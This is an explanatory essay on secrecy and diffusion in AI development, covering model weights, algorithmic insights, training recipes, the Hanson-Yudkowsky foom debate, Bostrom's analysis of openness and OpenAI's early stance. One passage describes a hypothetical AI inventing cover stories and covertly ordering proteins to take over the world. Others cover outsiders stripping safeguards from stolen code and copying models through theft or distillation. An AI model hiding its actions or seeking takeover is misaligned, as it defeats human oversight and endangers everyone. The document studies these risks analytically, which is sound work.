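# Secrecy and diffusion in AI development: what early AI-risk theory expected and what happened

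## What an AI project can keep secret

Secrecy in AI development means keeping models, methods or results inside the organisation that produced them, and diffusion is their spread to other developers. People writing about AI risk discussed both well before today's systems existed. They were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, and about who would build it first. Many of them imagined a closed project that kept its lead by keeping its key ideas secret.

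Researchers published the central ideas of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. The leading laboratories later stopped publishing much of their work, but rivals still matched their new models, often within months.

This history bears on three separate questions: whether early writers expected the builders of AGI to work in secret, whether they recommended it, and whether it was feasible. Someone could expect secrecy and deplore it, or recommend it and expect to be ignored, and neither opinion determines what a laboratory can actually hide. Feasibility also varies within a project, because an AI project has several secrets of very different sizes. A laboratory might protect a large file for years but reveal the idea behind it in one conversation.

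### How a language model comes about

A neural network makes predictions through a long series of simple calculations. It passes numbers through layers of connected units, and each connection multiplies what passes through it by a number called its weight. In a language model, the input numbers represent tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a prediction of the next token. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. To train the model, developers feed it text, measure the error in each prediction, called the loss, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this across billions of tokens. This produces the final model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines model weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

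Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train or run a model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) use a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token for training. Training a network with 1.5 billion parameters on one pass through 23 billion tokens therefore takes roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

Most current language models are transformers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design, which they built mostly at Google for translating between languages. Earlier networks for text usually read one token after another, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer in training handles all the positions in a text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Its core operation, attention, fits on one line:

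$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The tables Q, K and V hold these lists. Multiplying Q by K, with K's rows and columns swapped, scores how well each query matches each key. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, which are used to weight the values. In effect, each token takes in information from the other tokens relevant to it. The team trained its larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The team also published the architecture, the settings and the training schedule.

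A scaling law is a measured regularity that predicts how the loss falls as model size, data or compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at the AI company OpenAI, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and fitted, among others, this curve for loss L and compute C:

$$L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C_c$ is a constant, and the curve holds if the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. Under a similar law, doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by 0.95. These gains are small for the money spent, but some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate the loss of a model far bigger than any it had trained. The shape of the network had only a slight effect on performance, even when the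 ratio of its width to its depth varied fortyfold.

Nobody can extrapolate a scaling curve indefinitely. Its slope differs from one experimental setting to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

Building a model takes more than a formula and a curve. Developers also have to gather and clean the text, choose the settings, order the training stages, and work out why a run has gone wrong halfway through. Together, these practical choices make up the training recipe.

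### Six kinds of secret

It is doubtful whether an AI project large enough to matter could hide its existence for long. More people know this secret than any of the project's others, including all its employees and the people who supply its chips, electricity and money. Any of them could reveal it in a single sentence. Outsiders cannot build anything with this knowledge alone, but they can start a rival project or alert a government.

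Describing how capable the systems are takes a little more information, perhaps a table of test scores or a short demonstration. The people who train and test a model need to know its capabilities, as do the executives who decide on its release. A company that uses the model only internally (internal deployment) can try to limit the knowledge to those people. But even the developer's knowledge is incomplete. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have it.

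News of what an AI system can do gives outsiders a reason to spend money on matching it, even though it doesn't reveal the method. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier (2022) studied how other developers followed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped them up, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training tools.

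A project can demonstrate a result without revealing which approach produced it, so the fact that a particular approach works is a separate secret. This secret can also be stated in a sentence, and the researchers who ran the decisive experiments may be the only people who need to know it. Some rivals lack little else. Google's AI researchers and DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3. Cottier judged that they lacked only the knowledge that such models were useful and that scaling them up brought predictable gains, and once they had it they built their own. The same knowledge helped university departments much less. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3 no academic group, very small company or state laboratory had publicly produced a comparable model by itself.

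An algorithmic insight is an idea about architecture or training, such as attention, that makes a model more capable for the same computing power. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also use the term for practical know-how. They note that some insights take only a few sentences of ordinary conversation to convey. Experts at their workshop thought something like the attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Amodei, at CFR, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code".

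A handful of researchers can keep an algorithmic insight to themselves at first, but more people learn it as soon as engineers elsewhere in the company have to apply it. The insight is very valuable to an outsider with chips, data and skilled staff because it carries over from one generation of models to the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An outsider without chips, data or skilled staff can do little with an insight except pass it on to someone who has them.

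The training recipe is far bulkier. A complete pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and the code leaves out much of what the engineers have learned about why things fail. The recipe is spread across code repositories, internal documents, and the memories of people on different teams, none of whom may know all of it. Having it saves an outsider time and money. Cottier estimated that publishing every numerical setting of a model like GPT-3 saves a follower about 8% of the total compute cost (his 90% interval runs from 1 to 20%), and he guessed that the lack of open code had delayed two follower projects by two weeks and two months. These modest savings date from a period when developers still published most of their method, so they do not measure what a wholly secret recipe would be worth. He also thought that a core team needed at least two years of collective experience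 with training models of this scale, which no document supplies.

Model weights are a file. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* describes the weights of Claude, Anthropic's model, as a terabyte-sized file. Every cluster of servers that runs the model needs a copy, but hardly anyone on the staff does. An outsider with the weights and the hardware can immediately run the model, or train it further for their own purposes, without doing any research, which is why RAND called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Running a model is much cheaper than training one. Cottier put the cost of a day's computing for BLOOM, a freely downloadable model of about GPT-3's size, at $240, when training a model of that class cost millions. Having the weights is not enough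 to build the next model, although a skilled reader can work out some of the method from them.

The size of a secret is therefore a poor guide to its value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and much the same seems true of everything on the list. A sentence or a formula leaks easily, but it is most valuable to rivals who already have everything else. A terabyte of data is harder to steal unnoticed, though a much less capable rival could use it.

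A project also cannot choose freely which secrets to keep. A company that sells access to a model reveals that the project exists, that its approach works, and roughly what the model can do. It may still be able to keep the insight, the recipe and the weights secret.

### How a rival comes to have the same thing

Cottier used "diffusion" to mean somebody acquiring an artifact of AI research, such as a trained model, a dataset, code or an insight. He distinguished four ways this happens.

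The simplest way for AI technology to spread is open publication, in which the developer makes an artifact public or lets someone else do so. The artifact may be a paper or an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Publishing datasets, smaller models, software tools and descriptions of method also makes it easier for others to build a model that its owner never released, a process that Cottier calls a diffusion cascade.

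Under Cottier's strict definition, replication means that another team trains a model from random weights, with an architecture identical to the original's, and its scores on the same benchmarks (standard tests) come within 2% of the original's. Cottier acknowledges that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Few of GPT-3's followers replicated anything by this definition. Most did incremental research, making a fairly small change to an existing method and ending up with something as good or better. The distinction matters for secrecy because a team doing incremental research can do without some of the original's details and fill the gaps with its own choices.

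In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same result independently, probably drawing on some of the same earlier work. Strictly speaking, nothing spreads between them, but this still limits how long secrecy can preserve a lead. If another group will find an idea in six months, even perfect secrecy preserves the lead for only six months. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have needed six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws. His 90% interval ran from one month to eighteen.

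He set aside leaks by staff, espionage and extortion because they did not seem to have played a part in the cases he studied. A fuller list of routes would also include staff movement, learning from a product's outputs, and theft.

Knowledge spreads when researchers change jobs. Amodei helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before he left at the end of 2020, and he said at CFR that the colleagues who became his cofounders at Anthropic had been among the first to recognise the scaling laws. An employer can forbid departing researchers to take documents but cannot make them forget what they have understood, so job changes are best at spreading insights and the unwritten part of a recipe.

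Once a model is on sale, outsiders can also infer parts of its design by questioning it, timing its answers and comparing its test scores. How much they learn depends on the secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name the reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, as a concept that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Rivals can also copy some of the model's ability through distillation, in which they collect its answers in bulk and train their own model on them, without seeing the weights or the method.

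A thief could in principle steal any of the six secrets through a break-in, a bribed employee or a copied file. The weights are the obvious target for anyone who wants a working model at once, but at CFR Amodei was worried about ideas. He was sure that people were trying to steal the algorithmic secrets of American AI companies and thought they might be succeeding. He named no case, and he was asking the US government for help with security at the time.

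## The early picture of a closed project with a lead

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky writes about AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that published the book. They wrote most of it as blog posts in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that nothing else can keep up.

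Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main advances to itself and goes on improving its tools until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson described this extreme case of a closed project because he doubted that it could work.

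### Why one group might pull ahead

Yudkowsky also doubted that better tools for human workers could set off such a process. He thought AI could, partly because he believed intelligence depends mostly on a few deep design ideas. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same anatomy, yet humans can do vastly more. He took this as a slight hint that a few design changes can produce a leap in ability. At a 2011 debate, he guessed that about ten insights were still missing, and that perhaps only one or two were major. If he was right, a team of five with the missing idea could be ahead of a team of five thousand without it. He therefore expected larger gaps between AI projects than between, for example, nanotechnology projects.

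Yudkowsky also thought that existing hardware was powerful enough. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted how powerful the supercomputers of 2008 would be, and that they would match the human brain. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was right about the computers but had overestimated how much power a mind needs. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor took two billion steps a second, and Yudkowsky suspected that much of the brain's bulk only makes up for its slowness. He guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, but called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". The estimate matters for secrecy because a group that needs only a few desktops doesn't have to raise much money or place large orders for chips, so outsiders have little to notice.

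Yudkowsky also considered what one AI can pass on to another. He distinguished raw data from "cognitive content", the concepts and skills that a system has formed from its data. In 2008 a programmer could get a database of chess games, but nobody sold ready-made concepts to plug into a new program. In his example, two AIs see an apple for the first time. Even if they run the same code, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. Two AIs with different designs would have far more trouble sharing what they had learned.

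He thought code improvements would be equally hard to transfer, since a change that suits one system has no obvious place in another. He accepted that abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm, would be easier to transfer, but noted that only a few algorithms had ever come into general use. An AI that could understand such an insight and install it in itself could also do AI research, and he expected the runaway phase to have begun somewhere by then.

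Yudkowsky compared this runaway phase to compound interest. Someone who collects a fixed return m each year without reinvesting it has gained mt after t years. Someone who reinvests the returns follows a different equation:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=my$$

The equation $dy/dt=my$ describes something that grows in proportion to its size, and its solution, $y=e^{mt}$, is exponential growth. An AI that redesigns itself similarly puts its gains back into the process that produced them. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to die out or to accelerate sharply, and thought it unlikely to settle at a pace that humans could follow. If the improvements can't be transferred to other systems, the further gains they produce also stay with the original system.

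When research runs at computer speed, even a tiny lead can matter. Yudkowsky illustrated this with "uploads", human minds copied into computers. If uploaded researchers think ten thousand times faster than people, a fifty-minute lead gives them about a year of extra work, which they can use to make themselves even faster. The leading team could publish its method so that others could catch up, but it would then have to trust that none of them was holding back a trick. Yudkowsky used the example to show how unstable such a race could become. He didn't expect events to unfold this way, and he thought the world should avoid such a race.

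Yudkowsky's argument depends little on secrecy. The leader's advances don't spread because other systems can't use them, and if the decisive phase lasts days, rivals have almost no time to exploit a stolen copy. He predicted that growth would be local, not that AI developers would or should hide their work.

He did describe one way a project could benefit from secrecy. With some technologies, he wrote, nobody gets far ahead even if nobody shares. With others, probably including nanotechnology, participants who pool their results stay roughly level, while hoarding lets one of them dominate. He placed AI among technologies where progress comes in sudden jumps or is naturally hard to share, so even a sharing agreement might not keep the participants level. One of them could withdraw and build up private advantages "while monitoring open progress", using everyone else's publications without sharing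 its own results.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued briefly about detection. Hanson pointed out that an AI trying to take over the world needs physical equipment, which is harder to build unnoticed if manufacturing is spread across many suppliers. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently clever AI could invent cover stories, and could order custom proteins from a laboratory by post without raising suspicion. Hanson thought this assumed extreme intelligence in a machine that was a week old and had left no other visible mark on the world. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI's own cunning keeps the project hidden at this stage, so his argument is little help in judging whether its human builders could have kept their work secret in the years before.

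### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for office work. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that those usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

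Hanson then listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in any industry is ahead of the second best. The gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and if past success makes future success easier. It shrinks if firms need supplies from one another or can find out what the others are doing. Shared standards shrink it further, because a firm can make more use of leaked information when its own product works the same way. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread far more evenly than the first forms of life, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

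Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added some factors of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He and Hanson therefore largely agreed on which factors would decide the matter, but disagreed about what AI would be like. Yudkowsky pictured designs that differed greatly from one another, depended on a few big ideas, and made heavy use of their own output to do further work. Hanson pictured designs that resembled one another and contained many small improvements, with information leaking between them.

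Hanson expected AI designs to become similar because new technologies usually appear in many forms and then settle on one that later seems obvious. Early motorists could buy steam-powered cars, and some cities sent letters through pneumatic tubes. He saw the variety of AI designs in 2008 as a sign of an immature field whose researchers cared more about writing papers than about building usable systems. He expected commercial developers to try harder to match standards. Groups with enough standards in common could share improvements, and he thought they would nearly always beat loners who started from scratch.

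Hanson also thought the loners would lack content. He dismissed the idea that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He thought a mind needed a vast stock of inherited knowledge, including habits of attention that direct it to the patterns worth noticing. He admired Cyc, a long-running project whose staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand, and thought other developers might one day build on it.

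Hanson based this on an argument he first made in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky". Futurists, he wrote, keep imagining small units that supply all their own needs, such as space colonies or factories that fit in a box. A small group whose AI takes over the world is another example. That scenario assumes that progress in AI depends only on progress in AI, when in practice advances in one part of the economy depend on advances everywhere else. Yudkowsky conceded that a company that keeps its trade secrets in-house can't improve the chips it buys or lower the price of its electricity. Its discoveries compound only through the work it does itself, so it has to do a great deal of that work before isolation becomes an advantage.

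Hanson concluded that the next great jump in economic growth would be worldwide, but he allowed that it might be local if the barriers to sharing information resembled those between humans and chimpanzees more than those between farming societies. He favoured emulating human brains on computers as the route to machine intelligence, and he admitted that a group that found the last missing piece when computers were already cheap could gain enormous wealth.

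He also argued that if everyone believes the winner will take everything, each group has reason to hoard its technology and treat the others as enemies, and the belief becomes self-fulfilling. He advised projects to share information or buy shares in one another, so that nobody would lose too badly when someone else came first. Yudkowsky answered that cooperation among developers would not remove the danger he cared about most. Even if a whole population of AIs shared every advance, biological humans couldn't install the improvements in their own brains and would all fall behind.

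### How the predictions fared

Hanson was right about architecture. Developers have largely settled on the transformer, which now handles images and speech as well as text. An improvement to the transformer is useful to everyone who uses one, so algorithmic advances have not stayed with the developers who made them, as Yudkowsky expected they would.

The narrower question of whether cognitive content now moves between systems is harder to settle, and Yudkowsky still has a case that such trade is difficult. Developers can connect a network that has learned to represent images to a language model. They can also average the weights of two models that share a parent and get a working model that combines something of both. These methods resemble the trade he had in mind, but averaging depends on a common starting point and a shared early stretch of training, which the models of rival laboratories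 lack. Developers also tend to train each new large model afresh and discard most of what the previous one learned. The usual way to move knowledge between unrelated language models is distillation, which transfers behaviour but not the concepts inside.

The narrower point matters less for secrecy, though. He was thinking of AIs that trade with one another, but ideas can also spread through people. Even if two systems can't exchange concepts, researchers at a rival laboratory can read about an idea and build their own model, as the developers who followed GPT-3 did.

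The desktop estimate has fared worse. Much of the progress since 2012 has come from running fairly old methods on far more computing power. Strictly speaking, nobody has refuted Yudkowsky, because he was guessing what a very good design could run on, not how much computing people would need to find one. But a small group has to find such a design to pull ahead, and if that takes thousands of chips, the group can no longer be so small or inconspicuous.

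Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, which he thought was mostly bogus, since today's language models don't use its hand-entered facts. But they do learn from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that a mind needs inherited content. Their disagreement over how many insights AI would need is almost impossible to settle. Attention and scaling are simple ideas, as Yudkowsky might have hoped, but modern training also relies on many of the small fixes that Hanson had in mind.

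Yudkowsky gave his own verdict in September 2021, in an online chat with mostly anonymous participants, later published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He thought events had gone further in his direction than he had argued. He was surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more compute. That is a fair point against Hanson, who had expected intelligence to need a great deal of specialised content. The same evidence also undermines part of the older picture, since these gains came from added hardware and not from an AI rewriting itself in a basement.

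He also concluded that if AI can reach and pass human level without redesigning itself, it might stay for a while at what he called "interesting not-superintelligent levels". The leader would then no longer win within days, and competitors would have time to copy it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the value of a lead depends on how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, a six-month lead is ample, because the leading project will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it takes years, several projects may go through the transition at the same time, and a six-month lead is nearly worthless.

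### A project that has to keep its lead

By 2017 Yudkowsky was working with a scenario in which the leading project has to wait. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets out what an AGI project would need to be safe to join. He wrote it in November 2017 in reply to a researcher's question, and MIRI published it in May 2022 with only light editing. It calls for trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, and people who understand the difficulty of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its builders intend. The other three requirements, closure, operational security and resources, concern secrecy and the lead it protects.

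He used "closure" to mean an organisation's ability to keep its research within a trusted group and to "prevent its release by sheer default". Operational security covers protection against theft, for instance by a foreign intelligence service. He described what token, improving and adequate efforts would look like for each quality, and in some cases an excellent one.

| Grade | Closure | Operational security | Resources |
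|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff may keep a discovery unpublished, at moderate cost to themselves | Strangers can't wander through the building | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more |
| Improving | A closed group works inside a more open project, with the leaders' approval | The project encrypts its files, and members of the closed group sign non-disclosure agreements | The project can reach a goal it concentrates on a year or more before the field |
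| Adequate | Everyone accepts closure, and people learn only what they need to know | A major government can't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort | The project has a two-year lead, and rivals might not catch up even if they tried |
| Excellent | (no such grade) | Military-grade protection | Much of the field recognises one project as the one to join |

Even adequate security in this scheme requires screening every member as if for a government security clearance and running the code in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks. Yudkowsky was wary of going further because military-grade protection would probably have to come from a state, and he didn't trust a state to command the project.

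Yudkowsky thought the project would need a lead of a year or more because of the scenario he considered most likely. In it, the project has built an AGI but can't yet rely on it even for the one limited task that matters, stopping anyone else from destroying the world with a similar system. Making it reliable takes at least another year. During that year, anyone who has the code could strip out the safeguards, choose raw ability over transparency wherever the two conflict, and run the system at full power. He expected this to kill everyone.

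A leak is therefore fatal in his scenario even if the thief means no harm. He thought disaster would follow automatically if the code reached the general public, and was extremely likely if it reached several intelligence agencies, because each would fear the others and at least one would misjudge the danger. Leaked ideas would be nearly as bad. He guessed that someone with the key ideas and architectural lessons could build a dangerous AGI in less time and with a tenth of the labour, by leaving out everything that made the original controllable.

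This reasoning is only as strong as the scenario. The figures of one year and one tenth are guesses, and he didn't present them as anything more. A leak would be less dangerous if the system became reliable sooner, or if hardware costs kept most thieves from running it. He also wrote about code, architecture and lessons learned, whereas RAND's 2024 report put the trained weights first. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Whenever the careful developer needs longer than the careless one, anything that spreads from the first to the second reduces the time available for care.

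In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had expected improvements to stay local because other systems couldn't use them. In 2017 he expected them to spread unless people worked hard to keep them secret. The two views are compatible, since a thief can run stolen code without adapting it to another system, and a person who reads about an idea can build a new system around it even if no existing AI could use it. But the later view gives a leading project much less reason to expect to keep its lead.

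Yudkowsky also distinguished what he expected from what he advised. He recommended closure, but he thought that no existing project met his standards. He wrote that closure typically fails when someone says that another group will publish a similar idea in six months anyway, and regards colleagues who disagree as arrogant. In his judgement, DeepMind came closest on resources but needed to close more of its research to build up its advantage. He believed that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had been aiming for such a lead until Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, set off a fashion for openness and an arms race. He offered no evidence in the document for this account of other people's intentions, but it shows that he thought the field had recently moved away from secrecy.

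The project Yudkowsky recommends keeps its code and ideas private but makes its existence public. At the highest grade for resources, researchers in the field know which project it is, and good ones join it instead of competing with it. When the document came out, Rob Bensinger of MIRI similarly said he didn't think a suitable project could exist in 2022 without his knowing about it. If one arose, he would generally want to announce it loudly so that people could put their resources there.

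Readers also objected to keeping the project closed. One pointed out that even excellent security doesn't stop researchers from leaving for a competitor. Another feared that a secretive group would fall into groupthink, since each additional person who understands a project might notice that it is about to do something stupid. The second objection applies especially to Yudkowsky's scheme, because he wanted the closed group to find flaws in its plans before those flaws killed anyone, and closure reduces the number of people who can look for them.

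### Followers within two years

In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said that even if a handful of projects cooperated, they couldn't prevent somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later". He imagined DeepMind building AGI first. Unless a government immediately stole the code and ran it with its limits raised, another developer would have its own system within about a year. If that developer were as careful as Anthropic, the world might survive a little longer. After two years, the technology would begin to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal from other intelligence agencies.

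The two ends of his range seem to correspond to different degrees of secrecy. He allowed two years for a developer that successfully kept its work from spreading. He expected three months if laboratories kept publishing until it was obvious that a system would scale to AGI, since almost everything a rival needed would already be public. On this view, secrecy adopted at the end comes too late, so a project has to withhold its intermediate results for years, while nobody can be sure which of them will matter.

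In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky also describes how a result becomes public in stages. A laboratory first has a result that it keeps internal. It may then announce and demonstrate the result, publish a paper explaining the method, release the code, and finally release the model. Each step brings the researchers more prestige and, in his view, brings AGI closer for everybody. He compares the time left before AGI to a common resource that researchers use up because their salaries and promotions depend on doing so.

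He also did not think that a company could keep its secrets just by ceasing to publish. If 150 employees knew an idea, he expected some of them to talk about it cheerfully over a beer with outsiders present. System administrators could copy the code and the models, and he thought that those of doubtful loyalty would do so once the stakes became visible. He wanted partitions inside DeepMind, so that small groups could work without telling the rest of the company and still be promoted for results that nobody else would read.

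He didn't believe that this would be enough. Persuading laboratories to close might buy time, but the time would be useless unless somebody worked out how to align an AGI, and he saw no promising way to do that. His pessimism about secrecy was part of a wider pessimism about alignment, so a reader who thinks alignment is easier than he did has less reason to insist on a two-year lead. He also said that nobody seemed able to run a sizeable closed project full of trustworthy people. One participant found this less daunting and remarked that DeepMind and OpenAI already weren't publishing everything.

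## What the laboratories published and later withheld

In the mid-2010s, the large AI companies published most of what they found. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu who regularly presented new work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. The companies also gave away software for building neural networks. Bostrom called this a high degree of openness, though not the maximum, since a laboratory could also broadcast its meetings live.

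Google's transformer paper, "Attention Is All You Need", came out in June 2017. It described the architecture and the training schedule and linked to the code. Vaswani and colleagues had trained on standard public collections of translated sentences, about 4.5 million pairs for English and German and 36 million for English and French, so other teams could start from the same data. They also reported which of their choices mattered, so readers didn't have to repeat those experiments. Using one attention operation in each layer instead of eight in parallel lowered the score on the usual measure of translation quality by 0.9 points. Changing how the network keeps track of word order made almost no difference.

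"Attention Is All You Need" disclosed five of the six kinds of secret: the project's existence, what the system could do, the fact that attention worked without recurrence or convolution, the underlying insight, and nearly all of the recipe. The sixth, the trained weights, hardly mattered because other teams could cheaply train their own.

### Why companies gave their ideas away

Bostrom's explanation of why companies pay for research and then share it with competitors starts with hiring. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications show other employers what they can do. The most capable young researchers have the most to gain from this, and every laboratory wants to hire them, so a company has reason to publish even if it doesn't care about scientific progress.

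Many of these researchers also came from universities, where people expect to share results. In the 2016 version of his paper, Bostrom cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1942 that scientists can claim only recognition and esteem for their discoveries. Later surveys found wide support for this norm among scientists.

Doing original research also maintains a company's ability to use other people's research, which economists call absorptive capacity. A team that works on a problem itself can understand a rival's paper quickly and judge whether to act on it. This explains why a firm would do research that it can't keep to itself. Publishing also hurts the firm less than one might expect, because rivals need time to copy even an idea that is free to use, and until they do, the firm is the only one using it.

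A company can profit from an idea that others are free to copy if the idea makes the company's other assets more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company that invents a way to reach deep ore still earns money from its own deposits even if other companies copy the method. Google was in a similar position when it published the transformer in 2017. It made most of its money from advertising, and better translation improved its services whether or not anyone else used the transformer.

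That last reason applies only when the model is one part of a company's business. Once a company sells access to the model itself, a rival with the same idea can take its customers. Hiring and academic norms are still reasons to publish, but the company could now lose much more business by doing so.

### Bostrom's case against openness near the end

Bostrom was mainly interested in a later period, when somebody is close to building an AI far more capable than people. He asked what separates one developer from another. If all developers can use the same algorithms, and perhaps the same code, they differ mostly in data and computing power, so more of them will be near the front and the leader's margin will be smaller.

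When the race is close, the leading team risks losing its lead if it stops. Suppose a control method depends on the details of the finished system, so nobody can complete it in advance, and it takes six months to design and test. A less careful team may take the lead during those six months. More competitors increase this risk, because a large pool probably contains at least one team willing to go ahead without safeguards, and because it is harder for all of them to agree to wait.

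Making an AI safe may also reduce its performance. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept the slower speed for a while and look for a better method, but one with a lead of only weeks probably couldn't.

The argument shows that openness takes an option away from the leader, but not that the leader would use it. If a company spends its entire lead making its system more capable, the world gets none of the benefit, so the case for secrecy depends heavily on who is ahead.

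Bostrom also took seriously the argument that openness makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for helping to found OpenAI. But who gains power from openness depends on what is scarce. If computing power is the bottleneck, free algorithms favour those who can already afford the most chips, such as governments and large corporations. If only one last insight is missing, free algorithms favour small groups, because nobody has to rediscover everything else first. The trouble universities had in following GPT-3 fits the case where computing power is the bottleneck.

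Openness would also let outsiders look for faults. Bostrom thought this might help safety more than capability, since it is easier to fool oneself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He was less convinced that many AIs built by different people would keep one another in check. Developers who share code may also share its flaws, so their systems could all fail in the same way.

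Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and how it is run. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also intensify the race. For science and source code, much depended on timing. If advanced AI was still far off, anything published now would have spread by the time it arrived anyway, so early openness did little harm. A project might therefore start open and close later. But he noted that if a project can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

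In *Clopen AI*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) argued that laboratories could share papers and data more safely than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from a paper. Krakovna, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, suggested publishing the code that defines a system's objective and withholding the code that makes the system good at achieving it.

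Her proposal fits language models badly. From knowing that a model learns to predict the next token, the public can infer almost nothing about how the finished system will behave. The delays that Cottier attributed to missing code were also short, so keeping only the code private seems to slow others down very little.

### What OpenAI planned from the start

OpenAI had already adopted something like Bostrom's timetable in private. In November 2015 Sam Altman, one of its founders, proposed to Musk that the board should have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But the announcement he drafted in December spoke of "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible".

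On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his OpenAI cofounders a critic's message, which warned that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe and pointed to an essay called "Should AI Be Open?" Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied within the hour. The essay was about a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. Sutskever restated its reasoning that if a takeoff is hard, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enormous amounts of hardware to build the unsafe kind (Willison, 2024).

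Sutskever didn't dispute this. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term, and Musk's reply to the message was "Yup."

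The hard-takeoff argument depends on all of its premises. If progress is slow, an unscrupulous follower faces other developers with comparable systems, and the head start matters less. If safe and unsafe systems are equally easy to build, the published code helps careful people as much as unscrupulous ones. In Yudkowsky's 2017 scenario, which has the same structure, a careful developer needs more time than a careless one. OpenAI's leaders therefore knew the safety case for secrecy years before they had a product to protect.

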